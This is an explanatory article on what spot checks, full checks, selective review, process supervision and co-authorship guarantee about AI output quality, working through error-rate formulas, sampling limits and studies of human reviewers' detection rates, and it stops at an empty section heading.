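# What different kinds of human involvement guarantee about the quality of AI output

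## What kinds of human involvement are there, and what could each guarantee?

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor what an AI system does, judge its output and step in when something is wrong. Hospitals, insurers and software companies use AI to draft large numbers of documents, and often reassure customers and patients that a human was involved. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also relies on human involvement, requiring people to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight by its purpose, as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. They also observe that people who propose oversight as a safeguard typically don't specify what it should involve.

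A growing number of studies find that people are more comfortable with AI when a human takes part. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI tool to plan treatments. One applies the plans without review, while the other has doctors review them. Patients may well trust the second hospital more, even if the doctors' approval doesn't change how accurate the plans are.

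### One report, handled in four ways

Suppose an insurer has an AI system write a report on every claim, and take one of these reports, about a flooded kitchen.

If the insurer relies on a spot check, a member of staff reads a sample of a few hundred reports from the year's output and infers the quality of the rest. The kitchen report was probably not in the sample, in which case nobody has read it. Under a full check, a claims handler reads every report, including the kitchen report, before it goes out.

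Process supervision involves a person earlier, while the AI is still working. An employee approves the AI's plan, watches which policy documents and photographs it consults, and can halt it midway, but may never read the finished text. (In machine learning, the phrase also has the narrower sense of training a model on feedback about each step of its work.) In co-authorship, the handler and the AI write the report together. The handler writes down some findings, the AI turns them into prose, the handler rewrites a paragraph, and the AI adds a calculation. The finished report goes out with no separate check.

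In all four cases, the insurer can truthfully say that a human was involved. It could also say so of a selective check, a variant of the full check in which a person reads only the reports flagged as risky, such as those the AI marks as low-confidence. Actual practice is about as varied. IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows* reports on a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey. In that survey, 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that employees review all of its content before use, and a similar share said that employees check 20% of it or less.

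### Three things a guarantee can mean

A guarantee about the insurer's reports could be a claim about the batch, such as that at most 2% of this year's reports contain a serious error. It could be a claim that someone has good grounds for thinking the kitchen report in particular is right. Or it could name a person who must explain the report and bear the consequences if it turns out to be wrong. One of these guarantees can easily hold without the others. A batch with an excellent error rate can still contain bad reports, and the homeowner with the flooded kitchen may have one of them. A handler can sign a report and later lose their job over it without having made the report any more likely to be right.

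A spot check can support the claim about the batch. If staff choose the sample at random and recognise errors when they see them, they can use the share of bad reports in the sample to put a limit, at a stated level of confidence, on the share in the whole batch. The check gives only an average for the kitchen report. If 1% of reports are wrong, someone who knows nothing else about this one should give it a 1% chance of being wrong. The person who ran the check can take responsibility for the sampling and for the decision to release the batch, but hardly for a sentence in a report they never opened.

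In a full check, someone who did not write the kitchen report routinely reads the finished version. This can give assurance about that particular report, limited by the reader's ability to notice errors, and it makes the reader an obvious candidate to answer for it. A full check does not by itself produce an error rate, because readers cannot count the errors they missed.

Process supervision supports claims about steps, such as that the system consulted the right policy, made no payment without approval, and stopped when told to. A claim about the reports needs separate evidence that approved steps seldom produce wrong ones. The supervisor can answer for what they authorised, provided they had the power to refuse. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*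 (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), adds that human involvement should not be used to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

Co-authorship makes it clearest who is responsible, since the handler is an author. It is harder to judge how much co-authorship assures the quality of an individual report, because the handler knows the report intimately but has formed a view of the claim partly through the AI's drafts. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose testing for this by asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay, for example, could not have. Baum and Laux treat this dependence as a matter of degree and argue that effective oversight needs some capacity to assess the system independently, which such dependence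 weakens. Someone would have to measure the error rate of co-written reports on the finished reports, for example with a spot check. The different kinds of involvement can be combined, and often should be.

### The residual error rate

Three quantities determine how many errors remain after a human check. The initial error rate, e, is the share of AI items that are wrong before human review. The detection rate, s, is the share of wrong items that a reviewer both notices and corrects. The false correction rate, f, is the share of right items that a reviewer wrongly changes or rejects.

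After the check, an item can be wrong in two ways. Either it was wrong to begin with, which has probability e, and the reviewer failed to correct it, which has probability 1 − s. Or it was right, with probability 1 − e, and the reviewer spoiled it, with probability f. No item falls into both groups, so the probabilities add:

residual error rate = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the insurer's AI produces 10,000 documents, of which 500 contain a serious error (e = 0.05). Reviewers read every document, catch 70% of the errors (s = 0.7) and spoil nothing (f = 0). They correct 350 documents, and the remaining 150, or 1.5% of the total, go out with a serious error.

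The value of 0.7 is only illustrative, and setting f to zero is generous, since Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases. When errors are rare, a change in f affects more documents than an equal change in s. Here there are 19 right documents for every wrong one, so raising f by one percentage point spoils 95 documents, while the same increase in s fixes only 5 more. With s = 0.7 and f = 0.01, 245 documents are wrong after review instead of 150. If f reaches about 3.7%, the reviewers spoil as many documents as they repair, and the error rate is the same as if the insurer had released everything unread.

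The two rates also tend to move together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they tell bad outputs from good ones) from their response bias (how ready they are to call something bad). A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but reject more good work. Only better sensitivity improves one rate without worsening the other. In-Mind illustrates the difficulty with invented numbers, asking how often doctors who diagnose correctly in 80% of cases would know which answers to overrule from an AI that is correct in 90%.

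The insurer can't use the number of corrections alone to work out how many errors are left, either. Suppose the reviewers report 350 corrections, all of them justified. If they caught 70% of the errors, there were 500 to begin with and 150 are left. If they caught 95%, there were about 368 and only about 18 are left.

A selective check also misses the errors in items that nobody reviews. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of signals for choosing which AI answers to review, gives the error rate among the unreviewed items as e(1 − R)/(1 − b), where e is the overall error rate, b is the share of items that people review, and R is the share of all errors that those items contain. If the insurer's staff read the 2,000 documents that look riskiest, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors, then b = 0.2, R = 0.6, and the 8,000 unread documents contain 200 errors, a rate of 2.5%. If the staff catch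 70% of the errors in the documents they read, another 90 remain, for a total of 290. That is nearly twice as many as remained after the full check, but the staff read only a fifth as many documents.

The other kinds of involvement affect the formula differently. A spot check of 200 documents would include about ten of the errors, so it hardly changes the residual rate, but it is useful for measuring that rate. Process supervision, where it works, lowers e. The formula has no clear starting point for co-authorship, because there was never a finished document written by the AI alone.

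### Verifying against a target and judging without one

All this arithmetic assumes that "wrong" has a definite meaning. Frederickson argues that it often does not, in *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, an abstract for the November 2026 conference of the health-economics society ISPOR. Evidence synthesis means finding, selecting and combining the studies that bear on a medical question, and AI now does parts of it. Frederickson sorted the decisions within its common tasks into two functions that a human might perform.

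Verification is checking whether an output matches a target specified beforehand, such as whether the AI correctly copied the number of patients from the published study, or whether the study meets a stated criterion for inclusion. Judgement is choosing the target, or choosing between kinds of error. For example, a reviewer screening studies has to decide whether to keep one that only partly fits. Someone compiling every known report of a rare side effect would keep it and accept some irrelevant material, while someone who needs a clean comparison of two drugs might drop it. Reviewers also need judgement to decide whether two groups of patients are similar enough to compare, or whether to merge outcomes that different trials measured differently. Combining more studies makes the synthesis more complete but its data less comparable.

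An error rate is well defined only for verification. If two competent reviewers disagree about the borderline study because they have different purposes in mind, neither has made an error that a third person could count, so s and f are undefined. Frederickson argues that adding a reviewer does not help unless someone makes the decision rule and the tradeoff explicit. Once the rule is written down, checking whether an output follows it is verification again. The abstract describes a conceptual analysis with no measurements, so we can't learn from it how much human review in practice is of each kind. But the distinction seems right, and it applies well beyond medicine. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that an image shows a person driving is a classification task, while deciding whether it shows a driving offence takes judgement and more time.

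Assessing much AI output requires judgement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long texts and computer code often have no single correct answer to check against. A reviewer looking for unfair decisions has the same problem, because they must first choose among several standards of fairness.

Even where there seems to be a clear standard for errors, its wording can largely determine how many are found. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, tools that draft a clinical note from a consultation for the clinician to sign. They had the transcript of every consultation. AI models proposed candidate errors in 565 notes, and other model runs tried to refute each one under a strict instruction. This process found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. The researchers then reviewed a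 fifth of the notes again under a lenient instruction, keeping the model, evidence and settings the same. The share of candidates that the review upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the instruction. A physician on the team looked at nine candidates that the strict panel had rated important but rejected, and considered all nine to be genuine failures.

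The reviewers in that comparison were AI models, so it does not measure how much human reviewers would differ. It does show that e depends partly on how an error is defined. The count of 500 bad documents in the running example depends on the insurer having a written definition of a serious error and on reviewers applying it the same way. If the insurer cannot meet these conditions, it can still have a named person make the choice and defend it, which provides accountability but no error rate.

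### In the loop and on the loop

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" dominate discussion of human involvement, but people use both loosely. Baum and Laux define them causally. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that human's contribution, as when an AI sends a report only after a handler approves it. A human is on the loop if the process runs by itself but the human can step in to stop or change it, as when an AI sends the report after ten minutes unless a handler objects.

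These definitions describe where a person stands in a process, but s depends on what the person does there. A handler who clicks "approve" on all 10,000 documents without reading them is in the loop, because nothing goes out without the click. The handler's detection rate is zero, and all 500 errors go out. A colleague on the loop who reads closely and objects in time might stop most of them. Baum and Laux also conclude that a mandatory approval can amount to no oversight, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect better than a perfunctory one in it. Everyday definitions are even looser. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* includes people who give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions, which covers both a full check and co-authorship.

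One cannot infer s from the reviewer's effort or confidence either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people who oversaw AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, while the agents wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. How often they detected defects varied substantially from task to task, but their confidence stayed flat. Asking the insurer's reviewers how sure they are would therefore not reveal how many of the 500 errors they had missed.

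## What does a spot check tell you about the error rate?

Suppose the insurer's staff pick 299 of the 10,000 reports at random, read them carefully and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all the reports is wrong, a randomly chosen report is right with probability 1 − p, and all n reports in a sample are right with probability (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 299 would contain no errors slightly less than one time in twenty, and at higher error rates this would happen even less often. The staff can therefore exclude error rates of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but they can't conclude that the other 9,701 reports are all correct.

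To find the limit for any sample size, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and wanted to know how common it might be. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives the exact sample sizes: 59 clean items to exclude an error rate of 5%, 299 to exclude 1%, and 2,995 to exclude 0.1%.

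Batch size hardly matters as long as the batch is much larger than the sample. Finding no errors in a sample of 299 reports supports nearly the same upper limit on the error rate for a batch of 10,000 as for one of 10 million.

People can easily mistake the limit for an estimate of the error rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the 95% limit in later decisions in order to be conservative may backfire. Suppose the insurer is choosing between a new AI system, with no errors in 299 reports, and an old one, with 15 errors in 3,000. The limit is 1% for the new system and about 0.8% for the old one, so a manager who compares the limits will prefer the old system, even though nobody has found an error by the new one. The new system's limit is high because staff have read so few of its reports.

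A sample that contains errors still gives an upper limit on the error rate, but a higher one. One error in 299 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. In the running example, where 500 of the 10,000 reports are wrong, staff who recognise every error would find about 15 in a sample of 299. They could then put the true rate between roughly 3% and 8%. That range is wide, but it is enough to reject a claim that the reports are 99% accurate.

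### Rare errors and single documents

By the rule of three, ruling out rare errors takes a very large sample. Suppose one report in 10,000 contains a mistake bad enough to ruin a policyholder. A sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including that report. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need a sample of about 30,000 reports with no such mistake, three times as many as it produces in a year.

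With a fixed batch, staff can at least check every item eventually. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that finding no errors in a random sample of N(1 − 0.05^(1/m)) items is enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, m or more bad items among N. For the insurer's 10,000 reports, ruling out 100 or more bad ones takes a clean sample of 295, and ruling out ten or more takes about 2,600. Ruling out even one takes 9,500, which is nearly the whole batch.

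Choosing what to read more cleverly doesn't help much unless you assume something about where the errors are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that auditors who want a guarantee that holds wherever the errors are must read on the order of N/m items, even if they choose each item based on what they have already found. Their theorem is about relevant documents that a search has missed, but the same argument applies to errors in a batch.

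A spot check gives no evidence specific to any report outside the sample, however large the sample is. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on industrial inspection, similarly says that a company can be sure every factory part meets the standard only if it inspects them all.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Manufacturers have long had to decide whether to use a batch that they can't inspect in full. In acceptance sampling, they inspect a sample and use the result to accept or reject the batch. The US military first applied this method to bullets in the Second World War, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. Testing a bullet destroys it, so testing every bullet would have left none to use. According to the same page, the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether a batch is likely to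 be acceptable, not to estimate its quality.

The simplest plan has two numbers, a sample size n and an acceptance number c. The inspector accepts the batch if the sample contains c defects or fewer, and otherwise rejects it. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines two risks. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a batch with a defect rate agreed to be acceptable. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a batch with a defect rate agreed to be too high. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of a batch of 1,000 parts, a sample of 134 and an acceptance number of 3. Under this plan, the inspector accepts about 97% of batches with 1% defects and about 8% of batches with 5% defects.

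Requiring a clean sample, as above, is a plan with an acceptance number of zero, meaning that a single error rejects the batch. This protects the consumer with a small sample, but it often rejects good batches. If the insurer releases a batch only after 59 clean reports, it will reject 45% of batches whose error rate is just 1%. A larger sample with a higher acceptance number separates good batches from bad ones better but requires more reading.

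Acceptance sampling also offers a stronger guarantee, provided that the inspector fully checks every rejected batch and replaces all the defects. The only defects left are then in accepted batches. If Pa is the probability of accepting a batch of N items with defect rate p, the long-run average defect rate after inspection, which engineers call the average outgoing quality, is:

average outgoing quality = Pa × p × (N − n)/N

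The average outgoing defect rate has a maximum, however bad the incoming batches are. *Attribute Sampling Plans* works through an example with batches of 2,000 items, a sample of 50 and an acceptance number of 2. When 1% of incoming items are defective, the inspector accepts nearly every batch, and slightly under 1% of outgoing items are defective. When 10% are defective, the inspector rejects and repairs 89% of batches, and only 1.1% of outgoing items are defective. The outgoing rate peaks at about 2.7% between these two cases, when incoming batches contain more defects than in the first case but still pass fairly often.

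If the insurer divided its 10,000 reports into five batches of 2,000 and used this plan, it would have a 54% chance of accepting a batch with a 5% error rate. On average, about 264 of the 500 errors would remain, and staff would read about 4,700 reports. Almost all of the reduction in errors would come from the full checks that the samples trigger.

The guarantee concerns an average over many batches. Any single accepted batch can be much worse than 2.7%.

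### When the checker misses errors

These calculations assume that the reader recognises every error in the sample, but people don't, for reasons the next section covers. If the reader's detection rate is s and they never flag a correct report, they will see errors at a rate of s × p. With s = 0.7, a true error rate of 5% looks like 3.5%.

The same correction applies to the limit. If staff find nothing wrong in 299 reports, they can exclude a *visible* error rate of 1%. With s = 0.7, that corresponds to a true rate of 1%/0.7, or about 1.4%. To support a limit of 1%, they would need to find nothing wrong in 427 reports. If s is only 0.4, the original 299 reports support a limit of 2.5%, and if the reader notices no errors at all, a clean sample of any size sets no limit on the true rate.

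False alarms raise the measured error rate. If the reader also flags 1% of correct reports, a true rate of 5% shows up as 4.45%, which is closer to the truth only because the missed errors and false alarms partly cancel. If the reader flags a share q of the sample, the estimated true rate is (q − f)/(s − f), where s is the share of wrong reports they flag and f is the share of correct reports they flag.

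The insurer can't learn s from the spot check itself and has to measure it separately, for instance by planting known errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume a perfect checker for their main results, and extend one of them to imperfect checkers only where a minimum detection rate is known. Because a spot check involves so little reading, the insurer can have its best people do it slowly. The detection rate could well be higher in a careful sample of 299 than in a full check of 10,000, although the insurer would have to test this too.

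Missed errors do more damage to the guarantee on outgoing quality, which assumed that the full check removed every defect from rejected batches. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, both in the sample and in the full check, they will accept more bad batches and leave 30% of the errors in the ones they reject. With 10% of incoming reports wrong, the outgoing error rate in the textbook plan rises from 1.1% to about 5%. The outgoing rate also no longer has a ceiling well below the incoming rate, because the more errors a rejected batch starts with, the more remain after the full check.

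### What breaks the inference

The calculation requires a random sample, in which every report has the same chance of being selected. If staff pick the shortest reports, or the first ones of the month, the result applies only to short reports or to the start of the month, and letting the AI's vendor choose is worse.

Staff can also spoil a random sample by using it both to improve the AI and to test it. Suppose they find four errors, rewrite the AI's instructions until it gets those four reports right, and then say the sample has no errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari rule this out because the new instructions depend on the reports used to test them. The old sample is still useful for improving the system, but certifying the improved system requires a new sample.

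A random sample of individual reports gives a valid limit on the overall error rate no matter how the errors cluster. But if staff save time by reading 299 reports from one regional office, those reports probably share the same faults, and they carry much less information than 299 independent draws. Even a random sample can miss a small group of very bad reports. If the AI gets all 50 reports on burst boilers wrong, a random sample of 299 will include none of them about 22% of the time.

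Ahuja (2026) found such a pocket in *The Checking Problem*, which tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services. One model was right on 92.7% of items overall but on only 31.9% when it had to reconcile an account balance with a list of transactions. An insurer worried about this can draw a separate sample for each type of claim (stratified sampling), but each type then needs its own 299 clean reports to support a limit of 1%.

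A spot check also describes the system and its inputs only as they were when staff drew the sample. In a 2026 law journal article, *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues advise lawyers that they may need to validate again if the instructions change, the underlying model is updated, or the mix of documents shifts substantially. If the insurer samples in June and a storm brings thousands of unusual claims in October, the June result is a poor guide to October's reports. It is also a poor guide once the vendor updates the model, and the insurer might not hear about the update.

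Finally, the reader compares each report with what they think is the right answer, and they may be wrong. Ahuja generated most of the test documents by computer so that the correct answers would be known exactly, and ran several automatic checks on the figures. Every check passed, but one answer in the key was wrong. It put a client in a category whose thresholds the client did not meet, so the scoring penalised two models for being correct and made a third look perfect because it had made the same mistake. Ahuja noticed the error only because the result looked implausible. A bigger sample doesn't protect against this, because it only measures agreement with the wrong key more precisely.

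### Sampling the discard pile in legal review

Lawyers have more practice with these problems than most people. In American civil litigation, each side must search its own files and hand over the responsive documents, meaning those that fall within the other side's request. There may be millions of documents, so legal teams use software, and increasingly generative AI, to sort them into a pile to hand over and a pile to discard. An error in the discard pile is serious because nobody is likely to look there again.

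Recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review found, is easy to confuse with elusion, the share of discarded documents that are responsive. To estimate elusion, a legal team draws a random sample from the discard pile and has qualified people read it, ideally without knowing how the software classified each document. A search can miss a large share of the responsive documents and still have a low elusion rate, because the discard pile is often enormous. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, which sells review software, give an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are responsive. The review selects 8,500 and discards 491,500. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find ten responsive ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. At that rate, the review missed about 3,300 responsive documents, so recall is only about 67%. Even with a sample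 this large, the 95% interval for recall runs from 41% to 83%.

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) is the best-known demonstration of why the discard pile matters. It studied a keyword search system that held just under 40,000 documents for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. Two of the defence lawyers made 51 requests for information, and paralegals kept searching on each one until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and they believed they were getting that many.

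Blair and Maron then took random samples from parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside their own search results. Blair and Maron calculated recall for 40 requests, and the average was about 20%. That figure is a maximum, because the parts they didn't sample may have contained more relevant documents.

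The lawyers knew the case well and were not careless, but they saw only the documents the search had returned. On average 79% of these were relevant, so the results looked good. They did not see the documents that called the accident a "situation" or a "difficulty", which a search for "accident" missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari have since proved that judgements about the selected documents alone, however many there are, can't put any useful limit on how many of the discarded documents are relevant. The judgements would be the same even if every discarded document were relevant.

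Legal teams now apply the same kind of test to generative AI. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyses a case study in which an AI tool sorted 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation. An expert independently read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 of them responsive. The AI had selected 64 of those 73, a recall of 87.7%, with a 95% interval from 77.9% to 94.2%. The interval is wide because only the 73 responsive documents in the sample can be used to estimate recall.

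The same thing happens in scientific reviews. For *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a survey of research on AI-written code, an AI model decided which studies to screen out. A second coder, who didn't know the AI's decisions, judged a random sample of 322 records and wanted to keep 53. The AI had excluded two of those, or 3.8%. Because the sample contained only 53 relevant records, the true rate of wrongly excluded studies among relevant ones could be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence.

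Cormack and Grossman also show how much the results depend on whose judgments are treated as correct. Junior lawyers who had read the whole opioid collection rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents that they had accepted. If the junior lawyers have the final say on the AI's selections, its recall by the expert's standard falls from 88% to 59.5%. This could mean that the junior lawyers wrongly rejected responsive documents, or that they reasonably disagreed with the expert about what the request covered. Cormack and Grossman lean towards the second explanation, and point out that an expert who judged the same documents twice also disagreed with their own earlier decisions. The sampling interval doesn't account for this uncertainty about which documents are responsive.

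### Checking only what looks doubtful

A selective check also leaves some output unread, so its value depends on whether the risky items can be identified. An obvious signal to try is the AI's own confidence. Ahuja tested this with three tool designs on the six kinds of work, scoring 5,093 output elements, such as a single fee extracted from a fund document. The plain design only did the task. The second also had to cite its sources, state its confidence in each element and decline to answer where the document gave no support. The third did all this and then reread and corrected its own output.

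Ahuja aimed to leave no more than 1% of elements wrong. A person would have to review any element whose confidence fell below a threshold. For each pairing of a model and a task, Ahuja chose the threshold using half the cases, then applied it to the other half. Using separate cases matters because a threshold will nearly always look better on the cases used to choose it.

| Tool design | Share of output to review | Stayed within the 1% tolerance |
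|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also checks its own output | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The plain tool's perfect record follows from the calculation's assumption that everything reviewers read is correct after review. The tool's output came with no confidence estimates, so reviewers had no basis for skipping any of it. About 3.8% of its elements were wrong before review, so reviewers who caught 70% of those errors would have left 1.1% wrong, which is over the tolerance.

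The second design shows that using stated confidence can save a good deal of reading, but at some risk. In three of the 20 pairings, the threshold that worked on the first half of the cases let through too many errors on the second half. Ahuja describes the self-checking design as the only one that fails to hold the tolerance, but this seems to understate the second design's failures, since the two differ by only one pairing. The third design's lower reading load may not be a real improvement, because reviewing 44% of its output was probably too little. In hindsight, staying within the tolerance would have required reviewing 47%.

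The confidence signal was weak. Ahuja measured, in effect, how often the tool assigned higher confidence to a right element than to a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The second design scored 63%, the third 65%, and on summaries of real financial filings the average was only 52%. With a signal this weak, a reviewer has to read about half the output to find enough of the errors.

The study is small, with six tasks, four models and three repeats of each. Even if the 20 pairings were independent, 17 successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 62% to 97%. Four of the six tasks also used artificial documents, which Ahuja notes are cleaner than real ones. The exact percentages therefore probably wouldn't apply to an insurer's reports, but the method of setting a threshold on some cases and testing it on others would.

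The insurer's 1% tolerance allows at most 100 errors in the unread pile. If staff read the 4,900 least confident reports and these contain the other 400 errors, reviewers with s = 0.7 will correct 280 and miss 120. With the 100 in the unread pile, that leaves 220 errors, a rate of 2.2% instead of the intended 1%.

The insurer also needs to find out whether the unread pile really is that good. It can do this by spot-checking the pile, but not from the reviewed reports, for the reason Blair and Maron's lawyers discovered. If 100 of the pile's 5,100 reports are wrong, a random sample of 299 will contain about six of the wrong ones, and the same reviewers would notice about four.

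## How many errors does a person find when everything is checked?

People who check everything can still miss errors. To measure how many they find, researchers usually plant a known number of errors in some material, give it to people who are supposed to find them, and count how many they report. In studies like this, with no AI suggestion to sway them, people have found between about 30% and 85% of the errors.

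### Parts, spreadsheets, papers and drug doses

Factory inspectors are near the top of that range. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015), 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly more than the 80% that See gives as the industry average, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. Scrapping a good part only loses the factory money, whereas a reviewer who "corrects" a good report may send out a wrong one.

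In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had students check a spreadsheet for planted errors using code inspection, a software engineering method in which people read through a program looking for faults instead of running it. Students working alone found 63% of the errors.

Journal reviewers did much worse. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection named it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Some reviewers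 may have noticed errors they didn't report, but an editor can't act on those.

Schroter and colleagues also randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and the training made little difference. Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve peer reviewers' ability to detect errors.

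Many errors get through real peer review too. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. In 60 randomly selected papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper. The researchers considered 86 of these substantive. The papers probably contained more mistakes, since the checker found only 60% of the 90 mistakes the researchers planted in a separate test.

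Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before giving it. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses in a simulated scenario caught more errors than one but still missed many. Westbrook (2021) reports on an observational study of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Many of the double checks were "primed", meaning not independent, and these did no better than one nurse checking alone. The evidence as a whole is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies, and their quality varied considerably.

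Staff may also skip much of a required check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids to patients, 55% of hospital staff noticed a documented allergy, 55% noticed a drug of the wrong strength or form, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match the record. The median participant did one of the double check's seven steps.

The 70% in the running example is therefore plausible but not especially cautious. The rate seems to depend heavily on the kind of error. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers were particularly poor at spotting errors about the context of the study, which a reader can't find by looking for something odd on the page. An insurer's reviewers would probably notice an incorrect sum more often than a missing exclusion clause.

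### Checking AI text item by item

Few studies of AI text measure the detection rate this directly. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a finding that human review of notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often fails by mishearing a word, which can look out of place, whereas a generative model can leave out a symptom and still produce a fluent note. According to the same review, omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the clinician has to recognise what is missing.

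Clinicians who check an AI scribe's note have the advantage of having been at the consultation. Two of the three AI scribes that Fox and colleagues audited recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where no examination could have taken place. In one call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, and the note still described the rash as if they had. A clinician who reads that note with any care should recognise the mistake because they remember the call, whereas a claims handler who never saw the flooded kitchen has no memory of it to compare with the report.

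Clinicians' reports of the errors they find don't show how many they miss. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, including 141 who used AI scribes. Of those 141, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation. When asked how much of the documentation they correct, 41% said nearly all of it and 16% said a tenth or less. A doctor who corrects so little might have a good scribe, tolerate small errors, or overlook serious ones.

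*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of the rated notes. Fox and colleagues' own AI reviewers found omissions in 15.4% of a different set of notes. The two figures are close, but we can't determine from either study what share of all omissions the physicians noticed.

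Studies of AI-drafted messages to patients have a similar problem. Researchers commonly measure how much clinicians changed the drafts, which doesn't show how many errors they found or missed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports that, in real-world pilots, clinicians nearly always needed to edit them before sending. But the drafts tend to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so some of these edits may have only shortened them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) likewise reports that the drafts can contain both errors and unnecessary details.

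*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, October 2026) describes a more thorough full check, in a first-year economics course at a British university. The lecturer uploaded slides, readings and assessment guidance to Google's NotebookLM, which generates material from documents a user supplies, and used it to produce podcasts, lists of common questions, and study guides for half of the course. A named teaching assistant then checked every output against the sources before students saw it. The assistant checked whether definitions matched the slides, models and diagrams used the course's terms, examples suited the level, and the documents supported the quiz answers. Dang and Nguyen call the first drafts "usable but not releasable", and the assistant revised the prompt or regenerated the passage where something was vague or didn't fit.

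They compared exam marks for the two halves of the course with marks from the year before, when neither half had such materials. Access to the materials was associated with a gain of 2.34 marks out of 50, and the share of marks below an important grade boundary fell by 24.7 percentage points. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth.

Dang and Nguyen argue that weaker students gain most from this kind of check because they are the least able to spot AI errors themselves. This theory is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it, since no group received the materials unchecked. Any extra study guides might have helped the same students. Students may also have spent more of their revision time on the half of the course that had new materials. Dang and Nguyen also don't count the errors that the assistant caught or missed.

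The NotebookLM set-up is still a good model for a full check. NotebookLM works from a fixed set of documents, so the assistant could compare each output with known sources instead of judging an open-ended range of claims.

### Why people miss rare errors

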